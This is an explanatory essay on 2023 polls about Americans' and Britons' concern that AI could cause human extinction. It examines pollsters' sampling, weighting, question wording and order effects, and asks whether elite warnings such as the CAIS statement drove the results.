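# Public Opinion Polls on AI Extinction Risk in 2023, and Whether the Public Was Following Elites

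## What happened in 2023, and what needs explaining?

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults in the United States how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not concerned at all, and 13% not sure. Extinction concern, the share of respondents who say they are very or somewhat concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end of the human race, was therefore 46%. Most of the polling on the subject is also of Americans.

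Nearly half of a very large sample said they had some worry that AI would wipe out humanity. This needs explaining because the subject was so new to most of them. The idea had previously been discussed mainly by novelists, film-makers and a small circle of researchers. Six weeks after the poll, Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that Congress could not have held one like it a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

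### What people could have been reacting to

- November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, launched ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that answers typed questions in conversational prose). The month comes from CREST's *ChatGPT*, a note by a British centre for security research. OpenAI (2022) made the program free to use during what it called a research preview.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top 10% of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his blog that day.
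- 22 March 2023: this is the date on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and the signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from the research institute he founded.
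- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did, as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at the Senate hearing and told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".
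- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350.

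Only ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter came before YouGov's poll, and the letter had been out for twelve days at most. Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the CAIS statement came later, so they cannot have produced the 46%.

Much of the alarm that spring was about risks other than extinction. The pause letter asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it never used the word extinction. Hinton, in DW's account, talked mostly about convincing fakes, lost jobs and control. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Someone who followed all this closely would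 have heard a good deal of worry about AI before 30 May, but rather little about human extinction.

According to YouGov, the question immediately before the one about extinction described the pause letter and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". A second YouGov poll a few days later left out that question and again found 46%, so the warning is unlikely to explain the whole result.

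### How a poll like this works

How well a poll reflects public opinion depends heavily on how its respondents were chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. American pollsters often pick addresses at random from the Postal Service's residential list and write to those households. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys online, and sampling from it is much cheaper. Anyone can join YouGov's opt-in panel, but the company decides which members to invite to each survey, according to its *Panel methodology*. On most weekdays, YouGov asks a large sample of panel members three or four topical questions, according to its *Daily results*. The poll of 3 April, with three questions, fits that format.

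Because volunteers are not a random sample of the country, the pollster has to make them resemble one. YouGov (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for this called sample matching. The company first draws a random "target sample" from a source that represents the whole population. Then, for each person in that sample, it looks for one or more panel members who are as similar as possible on the characteristics that databases record. If the target sample includes a retired woman with a college degree in Ohio, YouGov looks for a panel member like her. For its second April poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov drew the target sample from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey.

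The pollster then weights the answers. If a group makes up a share P of the population but a share S of the sample, each member's answer is multiplied by P/S. Suppose a hypothetical sample of 1,000 contains 100 adults under 30 when it should contain 200. Each young adult then counts as 2 people and each of the others as 800/900, or about 0.89. If 60% of the young and 40% of the rest are concerned, the raw total is 42% and the weighted total is 44%. In the second April poll, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, party, and whether and how people voted in 2020.

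The method can correct only for differences that the pollster has measured. YouGov's list did not include use of AI tools, which seems to matter, since 63% of people who used them somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. If people who join online panels are also unusually keen on new software, the total will be too high, and weighting by age or party will only partly correct it. The panel also leaves out everyone who is offline. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, cites an estimate that 5% of adults do not use the internet. Even if none of them were concerned, the total would fall only from 46% to about 44%. OPRE is more worried about the unknown number of people who are online but would never join a panel.

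News stories usually sum up a poll's uncertainty as a margin of error. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. It gives the range within which, 95 times out of 100, the sample figure should fall around the true one. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5 it comes to about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 200 it is 6.9. For YouGov's 20,810 it would be 0.7, and one might conclude that the true figure lay between 45% and 47%.

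That conclusion would be a mistake, because the formula covers only the chance error in a random sample. Nobody knows how likely a given American was to end up on an opt-in panel, so Gallup thinks such panels violate the formula's assumptions. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, holds in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls. Pollsters have continued to publish one anyway. YouGov gave "approximately 3%" for its second April poll, and as late as May 2026 the pollster Gary Langer reminded a conference that AAPOR considers the practice misleading (Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*). Other firms report a "credibility interval" instead, which was plus or minus 2 points for the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*. It looks like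 a margin of error, but as AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) explains, it holds only if the pollster's statistical model of how the volunteers relate to the public is right, and there is no easy way to check that.

Comparing polls with known facts gives a better guide to their likely error. For *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center put the same questions in 2021 to six online samples of about 5,000 adults each and checked 28 of the results against government data on matters such as voting and health. The three probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average, and the three opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30 the opt-in error was about 11 points, and Pew traced much of the error to "bogus respondents" who answer yes to nearly everything. If the 46% were off by 5.8 points, the true figure could be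 anywhere from 40% to 52%. This range is rough because Pew did not name the opt-in suppliers, it balanced their samples with simpler quotas than YouGov's matching, and there is no government benchmark for fear of extinction. Still, even at 40%, the views of a very large minority of Americans would need explaining.

The 46% also combines people who were "very concerned" with those who were "somewhat concerned", and most chose "somewhat concerned". From the same data, a journalist could report that nearly half of Americans are worried about extinction or that fewer than one in five are very concerned. People can also be concerned about extinction without expecting it. A respondent might think the chance tiny but still answer "somewhat concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible. Others will have first come across the idea in the survey and simply picked an answer, which pollsters call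 a non-attitude. The share with no real view is therefore higher than the 13% who chose "not sure".

### Three explanations

People may have been following elites and the news. Political scientists call anyone whose public statements reach many people and carry authority an elite. An elite cue is a signal of where such a person stands, which others use as a shortcut to forming their own opinion. If people were following elites and the news, concern about extinction should rise in the weeks after a prominent warning and fall when news coverage fades. People who follow the news should change their views most, and volunteers who read a warning in an experiment should end up more concerned than those who did not. Where leaders disagree, their followers should split the same way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) named people as varied as the industrialist Elon Musk,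 the left-wing intellectual Noam Chomsky and the retired statesman Henry Kissinger among those sounding alarms, so in spring 2023 there was no obvious camp to join.

Another possibility is that the concern existed before 2023 and pollsters had rarely asked about it. If so, older polls with similar questions should show similar results, and the events of 2023 should have had little effect on the level of concern. A list of earlier polls compiled by the research group AI Impacts offers slight support for this. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel concerned, while 18% said it made them feel excited (the rest felt both equally). But that question was about daily life, and people can be uneasy about AI at work or on the phone without fearing extinction.

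People may instead have reacted to the chatbots themselves, rather than to scientists or newspapers. If so, concern should have started rising in the winter of 2022–23, before the pause letter, and should be higher among chatbot users than among otherwise similar non-users. YouGov's second April poll did show a gap between users and non-users, 63% against 37%, but age could account for much of it. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and over, and younger people probably also use the tools more. Most people who had tried ChatGPT by 3 April had also presumably seen only the weaker free version, because OpenAI reserved GPT-4 for paying subscribers and developers on a waiting list.

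These explanations are compatible. Different people within the 46% may have become concerned for different reasons, and some may have needed more than one. For example, films might have made someone uneasy about AI, a chatbot might have made that unease vivid, and Bengio's signature might have made it respectable. The 46 points therefore can't be divided neatly among the causes. If a warning frightens only people who were already impressed by a chatbot, removing either the warning or the chatbot would remove the same people's concern, so each would account for the full effect. It is more useful to ask how high concern about extinction would have been without the warnings, or without the chatbots.

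We cannot answer that from a single poll, because all three influences were already present when YouGov ran its survey on 3 April 2023. The films were decades old, ChatGPT had been out for four months and the letter was in the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction concern had been 35% in October 2022 and that chatbots and warnings added the rest. Or suppose that it had been 10% and the letter caused nearly all of the rise. YouGov would have reported 46% in both cases.

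Influence can also run from the public to the leaders. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it told reporters that the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment" and cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, the same figure Reuters and Ipsos had published two weeks earlier. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that his side had "the benefit of public perception". So even a close match in time between warnings and concern would leave open which came first. Settling that requires asking the same question before and after an event, or giving a warning to some respondents chosen at random and not to others. YouGov did repeat its own question on 20 November 2023, after every event on the list, and 43% of the 1,989 adults it asked were very or somewhat concerned.

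## What did the 2023 polls ask, and what did they find?

YouGov's question was one of many. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) identified some 28 high-quality public surveys on AI from that year alone. Those that asked about human survival got very different results. In one, 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In another, 76% of American voters were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. Both figures can be right because the polls asked different questions.

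### Who ran the polls

Commercial pollsters ran several of the 2023 polls. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) overlapped with YouGov's first poll in early April, and Ipsos polled for Reuters in May. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked Americans about the CAIS statement within days of its release. At around the same time, *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), from YouGov's British arm, asked about causes of extinction.

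Organisations with an interest in AI risk ran other polls. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported on an April poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities, which published another in June (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems, put YouGov's question into a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced the results of a July poll that YouGov had run for the institute. The institute campaigns for government oversight of AI and says its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns.

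AI Impacts warns in its running list of polls, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), that Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute may have agendas, and that Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. That suspicion doesn't fit Rethink Priorities' numbers very well, since its April 2023 poll produced some of the lowest figures of the year.

Rethink Priorities recruited people for its June poll through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. This method uses a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The researchers then use the model to predict the answers of every type of person in the country, and average the predictions, weighting each type by its share of the population. Rethink Priorities sampled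 2,503 people and analysed the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. These checks help screen out the kind of careless respondents that Pew found in opt-in samples.

The table lists the polls by fieldwork date, with the 2023 AIMS supplement at the end because it has no single clear date. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own and the rest is paraphrase. The entries for Public First, a polling firm, and Quinnipiac, which polled by telephone, come from AI Impacts' list.

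| Dates in 2023 | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 19 March | Public First | None named | 2,052 Americans | Chance that an advanced AI makes humanity extinct in the next hundred years | Median answer 1% |
| 3 April | YouGov | Own poll | 20,810 US adults | How concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
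| 3–6 April | Morning Consult | Own poll | 2,203 US adults | How concerned that AI could "pose an existential threat to humans" | 63% concerned (35% very, 28% somewhat) |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | Own poll | 1,000 US adult citizens | As on 3 April, after different questions | 46% concerned (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
| 14 April | Elsey and Moss | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
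| 9–15 May | Ipsos | Reuters | 4,415 US adults | Whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk | 61% agree, 22% disagree, 17% unsure |
| About 22 May | Quinnipiac | Own poll | 1,819 Americans, by phone | Whether AI poses a danger to humanity or will benefit it | 54% danger, 31% benefit |
| May or June | YouGov | Own poll | Britons | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" |
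| 1–5 June | YouGov | Own poll | 2,000 US adult citizens | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (the CAIS statement) | 55% agree, 18% disagree, 27% not sure |
| 2–3 June | Rethink Priorities | Own poll | 2,407 US adults | The CAIS statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree, 12% neutral |
| 2–3 June | Rethink Priorities | Own poll | The same people | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
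| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | How concerned about AI as a "threat to the existence of the human race" | 76% concerned (24% extremely, 19% very, 33% somewhat) |
| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | The same people | How likely that "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | 86% likely (28% extremely, 25% very, 33% somewhat) |
| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | The same people | The CAIS statement | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
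| 20 November | YouGov | Own poll | 1,989 US adults | As on 3 April | 43% concerned (18% very, 25% somewhat) |
| 2023 | AIMS supplement | Sentience Institute | US adults | As on 3 April | 52% concerned |

### 83% or 86%?

The AI Policy Institute announced at the top of its release that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but it gave the figure as 86% in the list of findings below. Axios' *Exclusive poll* and the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* both reported 86%.

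The toplines, the overall percentages for each possible answer, show that 86% is right. In AI Impacts' transcription, 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. The first three answers add up to 86%, and no combination of the four adds up to 83%, so 83% looks like a slip, although the AI Policy Institute has also displayed it on its home page. The institute seems to have made another mistake in the release, where it reported that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In AI Impacts' transcription, these numbers come from two separate questions, one split 72–12 and the other 82–8.

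The institute also reworded the 76% result in its release, describing it as the share of voters who "believe" that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The toplines show that the question was about concern, with the answers "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all". The 76% combines the first three answers, and 43% of voters were extremely or very concerned.

The 86% finding is much weaker than it sounds, even when quoted correctly. A "catastrophic event" could be a plane crash or a power cut that kills a few hundred people, and a third of the voters thought one only somewhat likely.

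### Extinction, threat and danger

Pollsters got fairly steady answers when they asked about the end of the human race. YouGov's three results were within three points of one another, and the Sentience Institute's was six points above the highest of them, which is not a large gap for two different samples. In 2023, between two-fifths and a little over half of Americans said they were concerned about extinction when polls used this wording.

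Vaguer wording got more agreement. In the same week that YouGov found 46%, Morning Consult found 63%. That 17-point gap is too wide to be chance, and it's about three times the average error that Pew found in opt-in samples. Part of it may come from question order, since Morning Consult's respondents had just read that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a pause. But the vaguer phrase "existential threat" probably also raised agreement. People who study AI risk use it to mean something close to extinction, while many others take it as a strong way of saying "serious danger".

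The rest of Morning Consult's poll suggests that many respondents took it that way. When asked whether existing AI tools were capable of posing an existential threat to humans, 61% answered "definitely" or "probably". The most capable of those tools was then a chatbot released three weeks earlier. Between 56% and 60% were concerned about AI matching human abilities, exceeding them or becoming sentient, and 58% were concerned about the current state of AI. These are very different worries, so the similar answers look like general unease about AI rather than a considered view of each danger. Two-thirds of the sample had not used any AI application in the past month, and about 40% had heard little or nothing about artificial general intelligence, the term for a machine that can do whatever a person can.

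The Reuters/Ipsos question is harder to interpret. Reuters journalists variously described the 61% as people who thought AI could threaten civilisation, who thought it could put the future of humanity at risk, and who believed it poses risks to humanity. These descriptions differ, since a civilisation can collapse and leave millions of survivors, and humanity could have a bleak future without dying out. Ipsos's summary has a more cautious statement, that the uncontrollable effects of AI *could be* so harmful that they would risk humankind's future. Anyone who thinks there is a small chance of this could agree. The 61% is therefore good evidence that most Americans did not rule out a very bad outcome, but it doesn't show how many expected one, or how many had extinction in mind.

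### How likely did people think it was?

Elsey and Moss thought that "concerned" could mean either that people found extinction likely or that it made them anxious, so they asked about each separately. 72% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot.

Elsey and Moss then asked how likely AI was to end humanity within a set period. In their poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. YouGov's second April poll had set no deadline, and 44% of Americans had rated it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. The answer options also differed ("somewhat" against "moderately"), so we can't attribute the whole difference to the deadline. Some of the people who gave YouGov high answers may have been thinking of the very distant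 future. Others may be quick to expect the end of humanity in general, since 18% in the same YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end within the next decade from any cause.

Some respondents may also have hidden their real opinion. People who are embarrassed to admit a view may still attribute it to others, so Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents gave that answer for themselves. The gap could mean that some people were hiding their fear, but it could equally mean that people overestimated how worried others were, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

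In June, Rethink Priorities instead asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but this is misleading because a few very high answers pull it up. The median (the middle answer) was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

Public First's median for a similar period was 1%. It offered six answers to choose from, whereas Rethink Priorities let people name their own percentage. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimates, if they have any, must be much lower than 15%, because people see several other dangers as bigger than AI. This seems right, since someone who gave AI 15%, and nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more than that, would have to think humanity would probably be gone by 2100. Only 51% of Americans told YouGov that the end of the human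 race was at least somewhat likely in the next thousand years.

### AI against other dangers

When pollsters listed AI with other threats, it ranked in the middle or near the bottom. In YouGov's second April poll, it ranked fifth of nine by concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%). It ranked seventh by likelihood. Far more people expected an act of God to end humanity (62%) than were concerned about one, while the share who expected AI to do so was almost the same as the share concerned about it. In Public First's poll, 56% were worried about AI, which ranked sixth of seven dangers. It ranked last for the risk of leading to a breakdown of civilisation, which 28% saw as real.

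When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% of respondents chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and only 4% AI. This is compatible with YouGov's finding that 46% were concerned about AI. Someone who worries about five threats and ranks AI third would count as concerned in YouGov's poll but would not be among Elsey and Moss's 4%.

British respondents could name up to three causes, and 17% included robots or AI. That was ten points more than in February 2022, and no other cause had gained. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead. YouGov also found that only 17% of Britons thought first of the apocalypse when asked about AI, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime hadn't grown, so the British seem to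 have come to see AI as a more likely cause of extinction without thinking extinction itself more likely. Britons and Americans ranked the dangers in much the same order. However, pollsters asked different questions in the two countries, so the 17% of Britons who named robots or AI as a cause can't be compared with either the American 4% or the American 46%.

### Age

The polls found different relationships between age and worry about AI. In YouGov's second April poll, under-30s were twice as likely as over-65s to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In Morning Consult's poll, taken a few days earlier, 63% of people aged 18 to 34 and 64% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about an existential threat. Elsey and Moss found that older people were less likely to think extinction from AI at all likely, which fits YouGov's result. But in June, Rethink Priorities estimated that adults aged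 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement.

Older Americans may dislike AI about as much as younger ones do but find human extinction less believable. That would explain why they agree that AI is a threat and should be a priority, yet say they aren't concerned about the end of the human race. YouGov's other results partly fit this explanation, since older people were also less concerned about extinction in general (29% of over-65s against 62% of under-30s). However, they were just as concerned as younger people about nuclear weapons and world war, so they don't dismiss every danger of that size.

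### A global priority

The CAIS statement is about what the world should do, so it is a poor measure of fear. People can agree with it even if they think the risk is tiny, for the same reason that they insure their houses, and they can disagree while being quite worried about AI. But YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute all asked about it in the same words, so their results can be compared.

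In polls taken the same week, 55% of YouGov's respondents and 59% of Rethink Priorities' agreed. Disagreement differed more, at 18% and 26%, probably because 27% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure". Among those who took a side, about 75% of YouGov's respondents and 69% of Rethink Priorities' agreed. The AI Policy Institute found much higher agreement, at 70% overall and about 86% among those who took a side. It polled only voters, some weeks later, in a survey with many other questions about the dangers of AI. Any of these differences may have raised the level of agreement.

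Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up on the minority who disagreed with the statement. The researchers asked a new sample whether they agreed with it and to explain why in their own words. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed, slightly more than in June. The researchers then sorted the comments of those who disagreed by theme, and one comment could count towards several.

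| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, for example) | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Many others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people who disagreed were more likely to make this objection than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), which may partly explain why the youngest adults were the least willing to agree in June. As Rethink Priorities points out, some of these people might well support action on AI. It also suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war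 may provoke a backlash, though it had not tested whether a statement without the comparison would do better.

Most people who answered "not yet" didn't explain why a future danger could be left for later. One remembered writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that 39 years had gone by. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Rethink Priorities found it striking that so many treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry. These respondents may have assumed, as some experts do, that there would be time to react later, but few said so.

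Few Americans said outright that AI would not wipe out humanity when a pollster let them answer in their own words. The table's percentages cover only the people who disagreed, so the 23.4% who expressed disbelief were about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of 31.2%). A few more dismissed the danger as science fiction or were sure that machines would always do as they were told. The real number of sceptics must be higher, because the researchers did not sort the comments of people who agreed or were neutral, and someone who wrote about climate change may also have thought extinction by AI absurd.

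## How much of the concern came from the way the questions were asked?

The way the questions were asked certainly produced some of the concern. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that the form of a question can move a result by ten or twenty points. Questions about human extinction are especially sensitive to this because few people have settled views on the subject. It is harder to say how much this effect added in 2023. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which designed its second April poll partly in response to criticism of its first.

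### How a questionnaire shapes the answers

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, a habit known as acquiescence. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, gave opposite statements to two random halves of an American sample. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Since these add up to 117%, presumably at least 17% of Americans would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

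Acquiescence may have raised the 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the agreement with the CAIS statement, because in both cases respondents had to agree or disagree. It probably had much less effect on YouGov's 46%, because YouGov asked "how concerned, if at all" people were, which respondents can't answer by simply agreeing.

Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones, which is called an order effect. In a 1948 American experiment, just over a third of people said that Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, nearly three-quarters agreed, apparently because refusing would have looked unfair.

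Asking about a danger can make it seem worth worrying about, since people may assume that pollsters only ask about serious possibilities. The way a pollster describes AI matters too. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% expected it to do more harm than good, while 9% expected more good than harm. When Elsey and Moss asked a similar question in April, 31% expected more harm and 48% more good. They thought Monmouth's phrase might have made people imagine something hostile. The polls also differed in their samples and answer options, so the phrase may not explain the whole difference.

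If a pollster leaves out "not sure", people without an opinion have to pick one of the listed opinions or skip the question. Many say they're not sure when they can. When Axios and Morning Consult asked whether AI was smarter than humans, 28% said they didn't know or had no opinion, according to AI Impacts.

### YouGov's second attempt

In YouGov's first April poll, people said how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported a pause, having read the warning from the pause letter, and only then how concerned they were about extinction. Anyone who reached the last question had spent the whole survey thinking of AI as a rival intelligence and a risk. For the second poll, YouGov used some of the feedback it had received from journalists and on social media, and asked its questions in a different order:

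1. How likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about it ending from any cause.
2. How likely AI and eight other causes were to end it, with "impossible" among the possible answers.
3. How concerned people were about each cause, leaving out those who had just called it impossible.
4. Whether they supported a pause in AI development.

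YouGov wanted to avoid treating extinction by AI as a given or frightening people about AI before asking about it. One in ten citizens said extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%, or about 51% of those asked how concerned they were. YouGov noted that another firm, Conjointly, had asked the same question with similar results.

This is good evidence that the warning in the first poll did not create most of the concern. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the warning and allowing "impossible" should have lowered the figure. Asking about the end of humanity over four time spans, and then about nuclear war and pandemics, may have raised it by making people gloomy, or lowered it by making AI look mild in comparison. A sample of 1,000 would also be too small to detect an effect of about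 three points or less.

YouGov could have separated these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the extinction question, but it did not. It did so for its question about a pause, where support varied by only four points across three wordings.

### More people worried about AI than about extinction

The second poll also found more concern about AI and nuclear weapons as causes of human extinction than about extinction in general, which seems contradictory at first. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of citizens said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it then named causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons.

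These answers are incoherent if we read them as probabilities. Let A be the event that AI ends the human race, and E the event that anything does. Whenever A happens, E happens too, so

P(A) ≤ P(E)

Suppose people say they are concerned about something when they think its chance is above some level, which may differ from person to person. Then anyone concerned about A must also be concerned about E, so the share concerned about E can't be smaller than the share concerned about A.

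The three-point gap in concern between AI and extinction in general could be chance, but the 23-point gap between nuclear weapons and extinction in general could not. The full inconsistency is larger. YouGov found that 17% of citizens were not concerned about any of the nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one, but only 43% were concerned about extinction in general. At least 40% of the sample therefore worried about a particular cause of extinction without having said, a few questions earlier, that they worried about extinction in general.

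YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. People find it easier to picture a nuclear war than "the end of the human race", and a vivid picture makes a danger feel more likely. Another possibility is that people who hadn't thought of pandemics when answering the general question, which came first, reasonably became more worried once reminded of them. Even then, their answers depended on the reminder, and a poll that names AI reminds people of AI in the same way.

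Answers about an alien invasion help show how much concern a question can produce by suggesting a threat. A quarter of citizens were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely, but probably few of them were very worried about it. AI Impacts suspects that surveys on AI attract an unusual number of absurd answers, and mentions "Lizardman's Constant", a joke name for the few per cent of people who will say yes to anything (in one poll, 4% of Americans said that lizard people controlled society). As evidence it cites three surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people said that AI was already smarter than humans, though some of them may have been thinking of arithmetic or chess.

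Many of the people who worried about aliens probably had better reasons to worry about AI, so the 21-point gap between concern about AI (46%) and concern about aliens (25%) understates how many people were really worried about AI. A more cautious correction is to drop the one in ten who were concerned about all nine causes. Some of them were presumably anxious people who meant it, but others will have been clicking down the list. Without them, concern about AI falls from 46% to 40% (36 out of the remaining 90), and concern about aliens from 25% to 17%.

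The comparisons between causes are more reliable than the levels of concern. If naming a cause raises concern about every cause by a similar amount, the gaps between them remain. Americans were more concerned about AI than about asteroids (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or aliens, and less concerned about it than about nuclear weapons or a pandemic. These comparisons don't depend on what probability "somewhat concerned" stands for.

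The gaps between causes aren't very reliable either, because naming a cause probably boosts some more than others. AI was in the news, and most people have seen a film in which machines turn on their makers, while few have seen one about infertility. Asteroids ranked below AI for concern but above it for likelihood, and they also ranked above it when Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause. These rankings show little more than that AI is somewhere in the middle.

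### Did people have an opinion at all?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that many answers in opinion surveys do not reflect real opinions. Researchers had asked the same Americans about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

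Converse also noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the link over four years should have been weaker. On one question, about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a simple model in which well under half of people had firm opinions and the rest gave random answers, or non-attitudes.

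Non-attitudes can produce steady totals, because random answers average out to the same figure each time. YouGov's results of 46%, 46% and 43% over 2023 therefore can't show that individual people held steady views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Americans had no view on AI and extinction and split evenly between "concerned" and the other answers, while two-fifths of the remaining 40% were truly concerned. Every poll would then find 46% concerned, with 30 points coming from people who had no view and only 16 from people who were really worried. Interviewing the same people twice, as Converse's colleagues did, would help show whether their views were steady, but YouGov's published totals do not show how individuals' answers changed.

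The answers can't all have been random, because they differed by age. In the second April poll, 60% of under-30s and 30% of over-65s were concerned about extinction by AI. If the same share of each group answered at random, those answers would add equally to both figures, so the 30-point gap must come from people with views of their own, who would make up at least 30% of respondents. This minimum is rough, because young people may just be more willing to tick "concerned". Pew found that opt-in samples were least accurate for adults under 30, and careless "yes" answers were a large part of the problem.

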